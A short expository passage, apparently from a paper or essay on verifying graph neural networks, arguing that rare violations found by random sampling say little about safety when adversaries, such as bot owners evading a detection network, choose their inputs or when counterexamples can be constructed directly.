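A small share of violations is reassuring only if the inputs arrive by chance. Liu and colleagues name fraud detection as a use of GNNs that is open to attack, and fraudsters choose their inputs. Suppose the modified network flags bots on a social network, and no account in the data has more than 1,000 blue neighbours. Sampling these accounts will never reveal that the network flags no account with more than 1,000. A bot's owner who discovers this can have the bot follow 1,001 blue accounts to avoid detection. If other owners do the same, violations will become common even though their share in the original data was zero.

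A rare violation can still be easy to find. Only 1 in 11 billion uniformly random graphs with 100 nodes violates the claim about two blue neighbours, but anyone who knows the network's weights can build one by connecting a red node to exactly two blue nodes. A solver that looks for counterexamples does the same without sampling random graphs.
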